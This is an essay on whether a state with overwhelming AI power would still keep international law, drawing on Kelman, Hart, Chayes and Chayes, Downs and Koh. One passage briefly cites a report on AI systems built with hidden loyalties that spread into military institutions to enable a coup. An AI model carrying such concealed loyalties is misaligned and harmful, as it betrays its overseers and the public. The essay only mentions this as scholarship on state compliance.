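# Norm internalization and legal identity as reasons for an AI-dominant state to keep international law

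## Compliance without sanctions, and the AI-dominant state

International law is the body of obligations that states owe one another under treaties and long-standing practice. It has courts but no police force. When a state breaks a rule, the response comes mostly from other states, which may retaliate, stop cooperating, or trust the offender less in future. One school of thought holds that states comply mainly to avoid these responses. Since the 1990s, several American legal scholars have argued instead that states comply mostly out of habit, because their own officials and courts apply international law, or because they see themselves as law-abiding.

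Advances in artificial intelligence give the dispute a new test case. A state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must admit foreign inspectors to its chemical plants. If it refused today, it would lose some trade, goodwill, and access to other states' plants. Suppose the state then becomes *AI-dominant*, meaning that its lead in AI is so large that other states can no longer do it serious harm, either by hurting its economy or by threatening its territory. The treaty would still bind it, but what reason would its officials still have to admit the inspectors?

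### Why conduct matches a rule

Conduct can match a rule for very different reasons. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor who later served as legal adviser to the US State Department, separated four relations between rule and conduct and illustrated them with traffic. English law tells people to drive on the left, and in England people do drive on the left. That might be *coincidence*, although coincidence hardly explains millions of drivers. It might be *conformity*: drivers know the rule and follow it when convenient, but feel little obligation. It might be *compliance* in Koh's narrow sense, where drivers follow the rule to gain a reward or avoid a ticket. Or it might be *obedience*, where drivers have taken the rule into their own values and would presumably keep left on an empty road at night. (In ordinary usage "compliance" covers all four, since it means only behaviour that matches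 a legal rule. The word has that wide sense below, except where Koh's or Kelman's sense is at issue.)

Dominance in AI removes the threat of sanctions, but its effect on the other motives for compliance is less obvious. Here a typology from social psychology is more useful than Koh's because it ties each motive to the conditions under which it stops working. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restates a distinction Kelman first drew fifty years earlier. *Compliance* means accepting influence to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. *Identification* means accepting it to maintain a relationship that is part of how one defines oneself. *Internalization* means accepting it because the behaviour fits one's values or self-image.

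The original experiment in Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) shows what he meant. Black college freshmen each heard one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as controlling things the students needed, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one without either condition. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when the speaker would see their answers. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed a change when they had the speaker in mind, and for those who heard the credible speaker, the change depended on neither condition.

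Kelman also described what ends each kind of behaviour. Compliance ends when people change their view of the conditions for reward, and a decisive lead in AI would change that view. Identification ends when they change their view of the conditions for a satisfying relationship. Internalized behaviour is more durable, but it can change if people come to think that something else serves their values better, and competing values can sometimes outweigh it. So even on the most favourable reading, internalization gives an AI-dominant state a reason to keep international law, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

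In an earlier experiment by Kelman, seventh-grade pupils read a message about comic books that went against their own views, and then wrote essays. Strong instructions and an assured reward produced the most agreement in the essays, but pupils with a freer choice changed their actual attitudes more. If states resemble pupils in this respect, which nobody has shown, heavy enforcement by other states might leave a state less convinced of a treaty once the enforcement stopped. All of this work concerns individuals who received a single message, so applying it to governments is an analogy.

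### What it means for a state to accept a rule

A state has no mind in which to hold values. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers a way around this problem, although he was addressing a different one. Earlier theorists had explained law through sanctions. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, thought we should look at the law from the perspective of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Hart replied that this leaves out everyone who treats a rule as a reason to act, an attitude he called the *internal point of view*.

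Shapiro (2006) argues in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that taking Hart's internal point of view means accepting a pattern of behaviour as a standard. People show this acceptance by following the rule, criticising those who break it, regarding such criticism as legitimate, and using words like "ought" and "wrong". They can have any motive for doing so. Hart's examples include long-term self-interest, inherited attitudes and the mere wish to do as others do, and a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary can still accept it in his sense. Shapiro therefore rejects the common reading of the internal point of view as moral approval. He also rejects the reading of it as simply the view of someone inside the system, because that would include Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only to avoid sanctions.

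Accepting a rule differs from sharing a habit. A group can share a habit without noticing it, and nobody criticizes a member who drops it. A rule exists only where people treat the regular behavior as a common standard and think it justified to criticize those who depart from it. Hart also held that a legal system needs officials who take this attitude, even if ordinary citizens obey purely out of fear.

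Shapiro does not discuss states, so what follows is an inference. A state acts only through people such as ministers, generals, diplomats and government lawyers. We can say that it accepts a treaty rule, in Hart's sense, when the officials whose work the rule governs use it as a standard for their own decisions and for criticising their colleagues. On this reading, the chemical inspectors get in because the officials in charge believe the law requires them to admit the inspectors, and would object if a colleague turned them away. Acceptance also comes in degrees. The foreign ministry may accept a rule that the president's office does not, and compliance then depends largely on which of them decides.

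### The external sanctions, one by one

External sanctions are the penalties that others impose for a breach. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, lists such sanctions in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He was looking for ways to make states and companies keep to agreed AI safety standards, but most of the items on his list would work for any treaty. How an AI lead would affect each of them is largely a matter of inference.

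Other states can restrict access to technology by refusing to sell advanced chips, chip-design tools or cloud computing. Brundage also considers remote off-switches in hardware already delivered. This sanction is most effective while a state is still building its lead, and it stops working once that state can build the whole supply chain at home.

*Trade and finance.* Tariffs, embargoes and limits on international payments do more harm to a state the more it needs from abroad. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, point out that massive economic growth could make sums that look very large today trivial. Foreign firms might also come to rely on the dominant state's AI services and lose more from an embargo than that state would.

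Revoking visas affects officials and business people personally. An AI lead does little to change that, but visa revocation was never a heavy sanction.

*Military action* is the last resort in the inventory. An AI lead would weaken it by producing new weapons and defences, or cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's means of striking back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out this view and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who claims the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

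States can respond to a violation by withdrawing cooperation. If one party shuts out inspectors, the others can shut out its inspectors, stop sharing intelligence with it, or stop extraditing suspects to it. This threat weakens if the dominant state can gather for itself the information it used to get through cooperation. It weakens more slowly where the dominant state needs something only another state can do, such as arresting a fugitive in that state's territory.

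States can hold one another to account through reputation because they expect to deal with one another again. Patell and Guest argue that a state with overwhelming AI might no longer need this system, or might care less how others treat it, so breaking a promise could have negligible international consequences. They think some consequences would remain, since ruling as a hated hegemon is worse than prospering as an admired one, but they doubt that these alone could make a promise credible. They are considering an extreme promise, not to threaten the survival of rival states, and the gain from breaking it would be enormous. A state would gain far less from breaking a rule about chemical inspections, so small consequences may matter more there.

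### Sanctions at home

A government also faces penalties from its own institutions. A court can order officials to follow a treaty that forms part of domestic law, a legislature can cut off money, and voters can remove a leader. These penalties are still sanctions, so a minister who admits inspectors only for fear of a judge is complying in Koh's narrow sense rather than obeying. But they do not depend on the strength of other states, so a state that no other government can punish could still have to answer to its own courts.

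These domestic costs may not restrain the state much. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the country. But they also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that such costs can make assurances credible.

AI could also weaken the domestic checks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few people might gain exclusive access to AI systems skilled in strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, or build systems with hidden loyalties that later spread into institutions such as the military. A state's lead in AI may also be held by its companies rather than its government. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending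 on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The government may therefore have to buy, borrow or commandeer the companies' AI, which adds another group of people whose consent it may need.

### Could AI put a state beyond punishment?

Writers on AI and security usually discuss an extreme form of dominance, the *decisive strategic advantage*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Patell and Guest define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. AI dominance is a weaker condition that requires only that others cannot do the dominant state serious harm, and it may be temporary. No state is known to hold either position.

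Several authors doubt that AI could deliver the stronger one. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender can multiply decoys cheaply. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs or nuclear torpedoes. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on the history of war to reach a similar view, arguing that opponents learn to be unpredictable and counter each innovation, and that no AI can reliably hack across an air gap, the physical separation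 of a computer from outside networks.

A small lead in AI might also not be enough to make a state dominant. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals who had only today's systems, but calls it plausible that the same AI would give no decisive advantage over rivals only slightly behind.

Fearon relies on defenders to adapt, but strategic forces adapt slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new class of missile submarine. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. If AI sped up science enough, an attacker might find and exploit a weakness well within one such cycle. Fearon's case seems the better supported for nuclear powers that have time to react. It does not cover states without nuclear weapons, since he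 accepts that AI could make conventional forces more effective against them.

The doubts also apply to some sanctions more than others. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but no government would use one because a neighbour had turned away chemical weapons inspectors. Everyday treaty law relies on economic and reputational sanctions, which could weaken even if nuclear deterrence held. Weisiger offers a partial counterargument. Military superiority did not let the United States impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, so even a dominant state may need other people's cooperation for much of what it wants. It therefore seems reasonable to treat AI dominance as a matter of degree. A state might achieve it over weak neighbours, or on minor treaties, long before it achieved it over a nuclear rival.

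### What might remain

Without external sanctions, three possible sources of compliance remain. The first is habit, the continuation of established practice. The second is bureaucratic legalism, the routine by which officials and government lawyers check proposed actions against the law. The third is self-image, a state's conception of itself as one that keeps the law. Hart's distinction between habits and rules suggests that habit is the most fragile of the three, because a habit gives nobody grounds to object when a leader proposes to drop it. Bureaucratic legalism requires officials who accept the rules, from whatever motive, and whom their leaders cannot simply bypass. Self-image is the closest to what Kelman called internalization.

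The main scholarly positions differ on how far these sources can be relied on. None of the legal scholars named here wrote about AI dominance, so this section infers what their theories imply for it.

- Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes hold that reporting, discussion and practical help keep most treaties working and that punishment seldom does, which implies that losing the punishment would cost little.
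- Koh holds that repeated interaction and interpretation carry international rules into a state's own law and procedures, so that a leader who wants to break them has to fight institutions at home.
- Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks hold that states take on the behaviour of the group around them under social pressure, often without being persuaded, which leaves open whether a dominant state would still have a group whose approval it sought.
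- On the legal-identity account, a state that thinks of itself as law-abiding has a reason to keep its treaties whether or not anyone can punish it.
- Sceptics answer that states keep the rules that suit their interests and their power, and they would expect an AI-dominant state to keep the treaties that still served it and drop the others.

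## The managerial model of Chayes and Chayes

Abram Chayes was a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes was a former undersecretary of the US Air Force. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They think neither this assumption nor the opposite one, that states keep their word only when it serves their interests, can be proved. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they see no obvious way to turn such a record into a compliance rate. They prefer their own assumption because it draws attention to things that officials can improve.

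Two years later they developed the argument into a book, *The New Sovereignty*. They review military and economic sanctions and conclude that few treaties authorise them, that states seldom use them even when authorised, and that the sanctions would probably fail anyway. They recommend replacing this enforcement model with a management model based on reporting, discussion and help.

### Three grounds for expecting compliance

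The first ground is *efficiency*. Governments have limited time and staff for analysis, so officials do better to follow the existing rule than to keep recalculating whether a treaty is worthwhile, unless they see convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Chayes and Chayes reach the same result through organisation theory, in which bureaucracies follow familiar routines and settle for solutions that are good enough. A treaty becomes one of these routines. Officials who dislike it usually argue over what its words mean, and anyone who proposes to break it outright has to do a lot of persuading.

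Their second ground is *interest*. International law binds states only with their consent, so a government need not join a treaty that would harm it. Negotiation can also change what a government thinks its interests are. Before the talks that led to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the American position with the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Governments then went through a similar process with one another. Such negotiations produce a compromise that falls short of what any one state wanted, but that most parties can accept if the negotiators have done their work well.

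The third ground is *norms*. People generally accept that they ought to obey the law, and Chayes and Chayes think the same is true of states. Their main evidence is the care that governments put into drafting treaties, which would be wasted if nobody felt bound by the text. But a government that expected to be punished for a breach would also draft carefully, so this evidence does not settle much. They also imagine the Soviet Union building a missile defence system. Without a treaty, they argue, the United States would have made a limited military or political response, but if the system had breached a treaty, the reaction would have been broadly hostile and would have damaged relations for years. A hostile reaction is an external sanction, however. The example shows that a norm can make the consequences of a breach worse, but leaves open whether the norm would restrain a state that did not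 have to face those consequences.

### Why states break treaties anyway

Chayes and Chayes think governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They argue that an apparent breach more often has one of three other causes.

- **Ambiguous text.** The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, US trade lawyers arranged for the Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Whether that broke the agreement was open to argument.
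- **Limited capacity.** Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.
- **Time lags.** A treaty may require changes that take years to carry out, so a snapshot can make a state look worse than it is. The START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, for example, spread its reductions over seven years.

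Lawyers would call these defences. If the other parties accept one in good faith, then strictly speaking there has been no violation.

George Downs, a political scientist at Princeton, thought ambiguity and lack of capacity were less innocent causes of noncompliance than they look. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) points out that negotiators often leave a clause vague because they cannot agree on it, and that a government can later use the vagueness as cover. Governments also decide how much money and staff to commit to a treaty, so a lack of capacity can be partly a choice. If Downs is right, clearer drafting and technical aid will help less than the Chayeses hope. If ambiguity were innocent, we would expect states to clear it up quickly once someone pointed it out.

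An AI-dominant state would find it harder to blame a breach on incapacity, since it could presumably use AI to collect data, write regulations and file reports. Its breaches would therefore more likely be deliberate. If this inference is right, technical assistance, one of the main tools of the managerial model, would do little to improve its compliance.

### How a regime manages a doubtful case

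Chayes and Chayes call the effort to talk a state back into compliance *jawboning*. Their clearest example is a dispute over a Soviet radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a large radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union nevertheless built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing northeast across Soviet territory.

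The process depends on information, so the Chayeses want treaties to make each party's conduct visible to the others. When something looks like a breach, the other parties ask the state to explain itself, and in practice it has to give some answer. They then examine the explanation in public and in private. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have put it outside the prohibition, and the two governments argued about that explanation for years, sometimes at the highest level.

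This scrutiny separates honest failures from deliberate ones. If the text is unclear, the parties can agree on what it means, and if a state lacks money or expertise, the others can provide it. If neither is the problem, the state gradually runs out of excuses. It must then either follow the rule or openly defy it, which Chayes and Chayes call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. The treaty remained in force throughout, and Washington never seriously considered withdrawing.

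The case is good evidence that a regime can survive a serious breach and correct it, but weaker evidence that argument alone brought about the correction. Although the Soviet Union was powerful, other states could still penalize it, and the United States had tied progress on future arms control agreements to the radar.

The process also relies on someone being willing to complain. The Soviet Union had earlier placed other radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence encouraged the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk. If other countries came to depend on an AI-dominant state for technology or protection, they might keep quiet about its breaches too.

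### Sovereignty as good standing

*The New Sovereignty* explains why even a powerful state would mind being caught in open defiance of the rules. On the Chayeses' account, as *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty* summarises it, sovereignty now means having the standing to take part in international regulatory regimes, rather than the freedom to act independently, which is the usual meaning. A state is sovereign in this sense when it is a member in good standing of the bodies that govern matters such as trade, aviation and finance, and it puts that standing at risk when it flouts the rules.

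Japan's decision on ivory illustrates the idea. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned all commercial trade in ivory. The treaty allowed Japan to opt out by entering a reservation, but Japan chose not to. The head of its environment agency said that Japan wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community". Japan had also offered to host the next conference of the parties, and people openly suggested that the other parties would have refused the offer if Japan had opted out.

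The theory rests on two premises that might not hold for an AI-dominant state. Chayes and Chayes apply it to "all but a few self-isolated nations", which leaves out any state willing and able to live with isolation. They also hold that no country, however powerful, can consistently get its way alone. Both premises were reasonable in 1995, when even the United States needed other countries' markets, bases and votes. But AI dominance would weaken some sanctions, including exclusion from international bodies.

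The second premise could still be partly true because, as Weisiger argues, even a dominant state may need other people's cooperation. But good standing would then matter only to the extent that the state needed that cooperation. Other governments might also be afraid to exclude a state whose AI services they relied on, even if it broke the rules. The Chayeses' theory therefore gives an AI-dominant state less reason to comply than it gives an ordinary great power.

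### What high compliance may hide

The best-known attack on the managerial model concerns what we can learn from a good compliance record. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

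Governments also choose which treaties to make. If they avoid those they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and sanctions will seem unnecessary, whether or not a more demanding treaty would need them. To allow for this, Downs and colleagues introduce the *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires a 50 percent cut in pollution is shallow if the parties were going to make that cut anyway.

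Their argument that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement comes from game theory. Suppose that a state gains G by cheating once, and that the other side responds by suspending cooperation for n periods, which costs the cheater L in each period. Let δ be the value today of receiving one unit of benefit a period from now. In simplified form, cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

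As a treaty gets deeper, G grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, so the punishment has to last longer. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of only two periods of punishment, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

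They did not consider AI dominance, but the formula can be applied to it. If other states can no longer do the dominant state serious harm, L is close to zero, and lengthening the punishment makes little difference. On this model, an AI-dominant state would keep only those treaties that it had almost nothing to gain by breaking. There are many such treaties. Downs gives the examples of rules for international bank transfers and for emergencies at sea, where each side does best by following the common rule. But he adds that a state that has grown stronger, as an AI-dominant state would have, might break even this kind of agreement in order to renegotiate it on better terms.

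The 1996 article did not test the link between depth and enforcement statistically, because strongly enforced treaties are rare. Downs tested it in his 1998 article, using data that he and two colleagues had gathered on fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

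This is good evidence that deeper cooperation and stronger enforcement went together in this group of treaties, and it counts against the view that enforcement clauses serve no purpose. But it does not show that enforcement caused states to comply. Downs himself raises the possibility that governments insist on enforcement in deep treaties because they wrongly believe it is needed. To test whether enforcement causes compliance, we would have to compare deep treaties that differ only in enforcement, and few such pairs exist.

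Downs calls the measure of depth crude. It records how much behaviour changed after states signed each treaty, and some of that change may have come from new technology or lower prices. All fifty treaties concern the environment, so the figure may not hold for arms control or human rights. We also cannot infer from a correlation among ordinary states how a state would behave if sanctions no longer hurt it.

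### Discussion in the shadow of sanctions

In his 1997 review of *The New Sovereignty*, Koh was sympathetic to much of the book but objected that discussion often works because governments know sanctions could follow if they don't give way. He went on to develop his own theory, in which states comply because international rules enter their domestic law. Downs also argues that the prospect of sanctions matters, comparing treaty disputes to plea bargaining, where the prospect of a trial affects the deal even though most defendants who plead guilty never face one. He concludes that the rarity of sanctions proves little, because states may comply to avoid them.

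The Chayeses' own cases give this objection some support. In the ivory dispute, Japan faced hints of American trade sanctions as well as the risk to its conference. After years of fruitless appeals, it agreed to a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes report these threats, and they never claimed that coercion plays no part. But because these cases involved both discussion and threats, they don't show how well discussion works by itself.

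Both sides also cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored them because nobody could check. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Compliance was close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes take this to show the value of rules that are easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000.

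The tanker case shows that some penalties could persist under AI dominance because they fall on private companies. Foreign port authorities could still detain a ship owned by a company from the AI-dominant state, though whether they did might depend on how that state was likely to respond.

### How the managerialists can reply

Chayes and Chayes wrote before the orchestra story appeared, but they have a good answer to it. They never based their case on high compliance rates, which they thought nobody could measure. The story is a stronger objection to scholars who did treat a good compliance record as proof that enforcement is unnecessary.

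They can also reply that shallow treaties may lead to deep ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 percent cut in CFC consumption, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Treaties on cross-border air pollution developed similarly. A strict initial treaty might have driven away many of the states that later accepted strict limits.

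Downs doubts that discussion caused much of this progress. The main American producers of CFCs had found substitutes, which gave them a reason to support a ban. He also compared fourteen environmental agreements that began with broad membership and soft obligations with seven that began with fewer members and stronger enforcement. By his rough measure, the typical strict agreement was 53 percent deeper, and nearly a third of the broad ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The samples are small, and states that join strict agreements may already be more committed.

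The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Downs and colleagues accept that most agreements need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best way to handle breaches. They even say that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. The managerial model therefore seems sound for the many treaties that require little of their members. The evidence for it is much thinner for treaties that require a state to give up something valuable, which an AI-dominant state would be most tempted to break.

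### Which grounds would AI dominance leave standing?

Chayes and Chayes did not discuss a state beyond punishment, so the answer has to be inferred from what they say about each ground.

The efficiency argument would hold only partly. It applies until there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed, and a decisive lead in AI would be such evidence. Leaders would have good reason to reconsider the treaties that restrict them most, such as those on weapons, but less reason to reconsider the rest. The Chayeses cite a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States had made by 1979. No government could reconsider that many at once, unless AI made the analysis very easy. Leaders could therefore keep following minor treaties out of routine for some time after they had begun to reconsider major ones.

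Interest would be the least reliable reason for a dominant state to keep international law. A treaty reflects a bargain between states as they were when they negotiated it, and Chayes and Chayes accept that deliberate breaches are more likely when circumstances have changed significantly. A dominant state could also demand new terms or abandon the talks. The United States did something like this when a new administration rejected the Law of the Sea Convention after more than a decade of negotiations that the country had sponsored. Treaties that still suited the dominant state would survive, as a sceptic would also predict.

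Norms are the reason for compliance most likely to survive, because a sense of obligation need not depend on what other states can do. But Chayes and Chayes explain norms less than their other reasons. They say that people accept a duty to obey the law "as a result of socialization or otherwise" and that states do the same, but they don't explain how governments come to accept this duty or why they might stop.

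A norm can also survive while the rule it supports gets weaker. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, and Congress insisted that the tests respect the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed internal rules, and the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar tests by the Soviet Union. Officials in an AI-dominant state could be just as conscientious and still drift towards readings that suited their own government, with no other state strong enough to make them reconsider.

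## Koh's transnational legal process

Chayes and Chayes say little about how a government comes to feel bound by a treaty. Koh has been trying to explain this since the 1990s. In what he calls *transnational legal process*, campaigners, litigants and officials bring an international rule before a body that can interpret it, then work to get that interpretation written into the state's own law and procedures.

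Koh contrasts this with the usual "horizontal" picture, in which governments put pressure on one another, as when Canada urges Japan to join a treaty. He is more interested in the "vertical" route, by which a rule agreed between governments passes down into domestic law.

### From an international rule to a domestic one

In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, Koh (1999) divides the process into stages. In *interaction*, someone forces an encounter in a forum that can declare the law, for example by suing a government. In *interpretation*, the forum decides what the rule requires in that case. In *internalization*, whoever won the argument tries to make the state adopt the decision into its own legal system. Koh sometimes adds obedience as a fourth stage. The cycle usually has to repeat and can run for decades.

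In 1980 a US federal appeals court held that Paraguayan victims could sue a Paraguayan official for torture under an eighteenth-century American statute. Other courts followed, and in the early 1990s Congress drew on their rulings when it passed a law giving torture victims a right to sue. Koh thinks this law helped persuade doubtful officials in the first Bush administration to accept the UN Torture Convention. All three branches had adopted a rule against torture, but the executive found ways around it after the attacks of September 2001, when Justice Department lawyers wrote classified opinions that reinterpreted it. In *Why Transnational Law Matters*, Koh (2006) conceded that Americans were still arguing over whether their government had really given up torture.

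Koh names several kinds of people who drive the process:

- **Norm entrepreneurs** are private people or groups who campaign for a rule, such as the British campaigners against the slave trade, or Henri Dunant, who founded the Red Cross.
- **Governmental norm sponsors** are officials who use their position to promote it.
- **Issue networks** connect campaigners, officials, academics and foundations in different countries who work on the same problem.
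- **Interpretive communities** include the courts, treaty bodies, legislatures and scholars who define the rule and judge whether someone has broken it.

All of them took part in the campaign against landmines. Activists met in Washington at the end of 1991 and founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They found a sponsor in Senator Patrick Leahy, whose bill stopped American exports of mines for a year. When talks at the United Nations stalled, the campaigners and sympathetic governments set up their own negotiations, and more than 120 states signed the resulting treaty. The United States did not, but it stopped selling mines and promised to sign by 2006. Koh thought in 1999 that the country might fully internalize the ban within a decade. The deadline passed without an American signature. The campaign therefore changed a powerful state's behavior only marginally and left it free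 to keep a weapon its generals wanted.

A rule can take hold in a state in three ways. *Social internalization* means the public regards the rule as so legitimate that most people follow it. *Political internalization* means the governing elite accepts the rule and argues for it as policy. *Legal internalization* means the rule has entered domestic law through executive action, a statute or a court ruling. The order varies. The United States led the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948, and the rule against genocide had wide public support long before the country made the convention domestic law in 1988.

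The differences could matter a good deal for a state that nobody can punish, although Koh does not draw this conclusion. Political acceptance can disappear at the next election, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals, reinterprets or defies it, and each of these gives opponents a chance to object.

### How compliance becomes a habit

Koh expects compliance to become routine once a rule is part of domestic law. Governments give in-house lawyers the job of checking policy against it. Agencies write standard procedures, much as companies do for workplace safety, and those procedures become harder to undo as later decisions build on them. Officials learn to avoid anything that might look unlawful at home. Different policies also come to rely on the same rule, so breaking it in one area causes trouble in another.

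Koh thinks that taking part in the transnational legal process changes what a state wants. Rational-choice theorists take a state's interests as given and treat law as something that changes the incentives for pursuing them. Koh replies that those interests are partly a product of culture and learning. Agencies and interest groups that have adapted to a rule dislike the disruption a breach causes, and they press their leaders to comply again.

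An incident off Florida illustrates the mechanism. In 1988 the United States extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, and the Coast Guard wrote the new limit into its procedures. Four years later the government began sending back Haitian refugees it caught on the high seas, while bringing those who had reached territorial waters ashore for immigration proceedings. In November 1992 the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles out and planned to return its passengers to Haiti. Then a Justice Department official learned of a 1988 legal opinion on the twelve-mile limit, the departments conferred, and the Coast Guard brought the boat in. Koh mentions no foreign pressure. This is decent evidence that a legal routine can override officials' plans, but it concerns one boat, and the government gave up very little by letting it land.

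External sanctions still have a place in the theory. Koh compares the growth of obedience to his own use of seat belts. He started wearing one partly because the police were handing out tickets and partly to avoid injury, and public slogans, new laws and noisy alarms in cars reinforced the habit. His children, who grew up with seat belts, simply think that law-abiding people wear them. South Africa is his example of a state that changed in this way, after years of heavy outside pressure. If habits of obedience usually need some coercion to get started, an AI-dominant state might keep the rules it had internalized while others could still punish it, but never internalize those it accepted later.

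Koh is less clear about what the habit consists of. He defines obedience as making a rule part of one's own values, but he also writes that nations obey out of "a perceived self-interest that becomes institutional habit". The difference would probably matter under AI dominance. An official who values a rule has a reason to defend it when circumstances change, whereas a habit that began as self-interest is protected only by the effort of changing it once that interest is gone.

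### The ABM Treaty as a test

The American dispute over the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement at issue in the Krasnoyarsk case, is a harder test because a powerful state wanted to escape a treaty to gain a technological lead. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. In 1983 President Reagan started a programme to build such defences. In October 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty that allowed both sides to develop and test, but not deploy, lasers and other devices that had not existed in 1972. The reading came from the State Department's legal adviser, the kind of official Koh relies on to keep a government within the law.

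Senators objected that a president could not change the meaning of a treaty after the Senate had approved it. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded in 1987 from the record of the 1972 hearings that the Senate had approved the narrow reading. Former defence secretaries, arms control groups and people who had negotiated the treaty took the same side. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the original, narrow reading.

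Koh saw this as a victory for transnational legal process, and the case includes all of his stages. Private groups and senators provoked the argument, the Senate gave an authoritative interpretation, and Congress turned it into law through the budget. But the case is weaker as evidence that compliance had become a habit. Allied governments protested too, and many of the administration's opponents in Congress disliked the programme for its cost and its effect on the arms race. The tests that the narrow reading ruled out were mostly years away. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Clinton was cutting the programme, so he gave up little by returning to the narrow reading.

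The treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia, much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, called the decision a mistake and responded mainly by abandoning an arms treaty that had never taken effect.

Koh could fairly cite the way the United States left the ABM Treaty as support for his theory. The Bush administration waited out the notice period rather than revive the broad reading, and in October 2001 the Pentagon had already postponed some tests that might have breached the treaty. But nearly thirty years of participation had not changed American interests enough to keep the country in. Of Koh's examples, this one most resembles the position of an AI-dominant state, because the gain was military and technological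 and the other party could do little about it. It suggests that domestic institutions can stop a government from cheating on a treaty without stopping it from leaving. Many treaties allow exit, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only ninety days' notice. An AI-dominant state could therefore comply with its treaties for as long as it belonged to them and still withdraw from those that got in its way.

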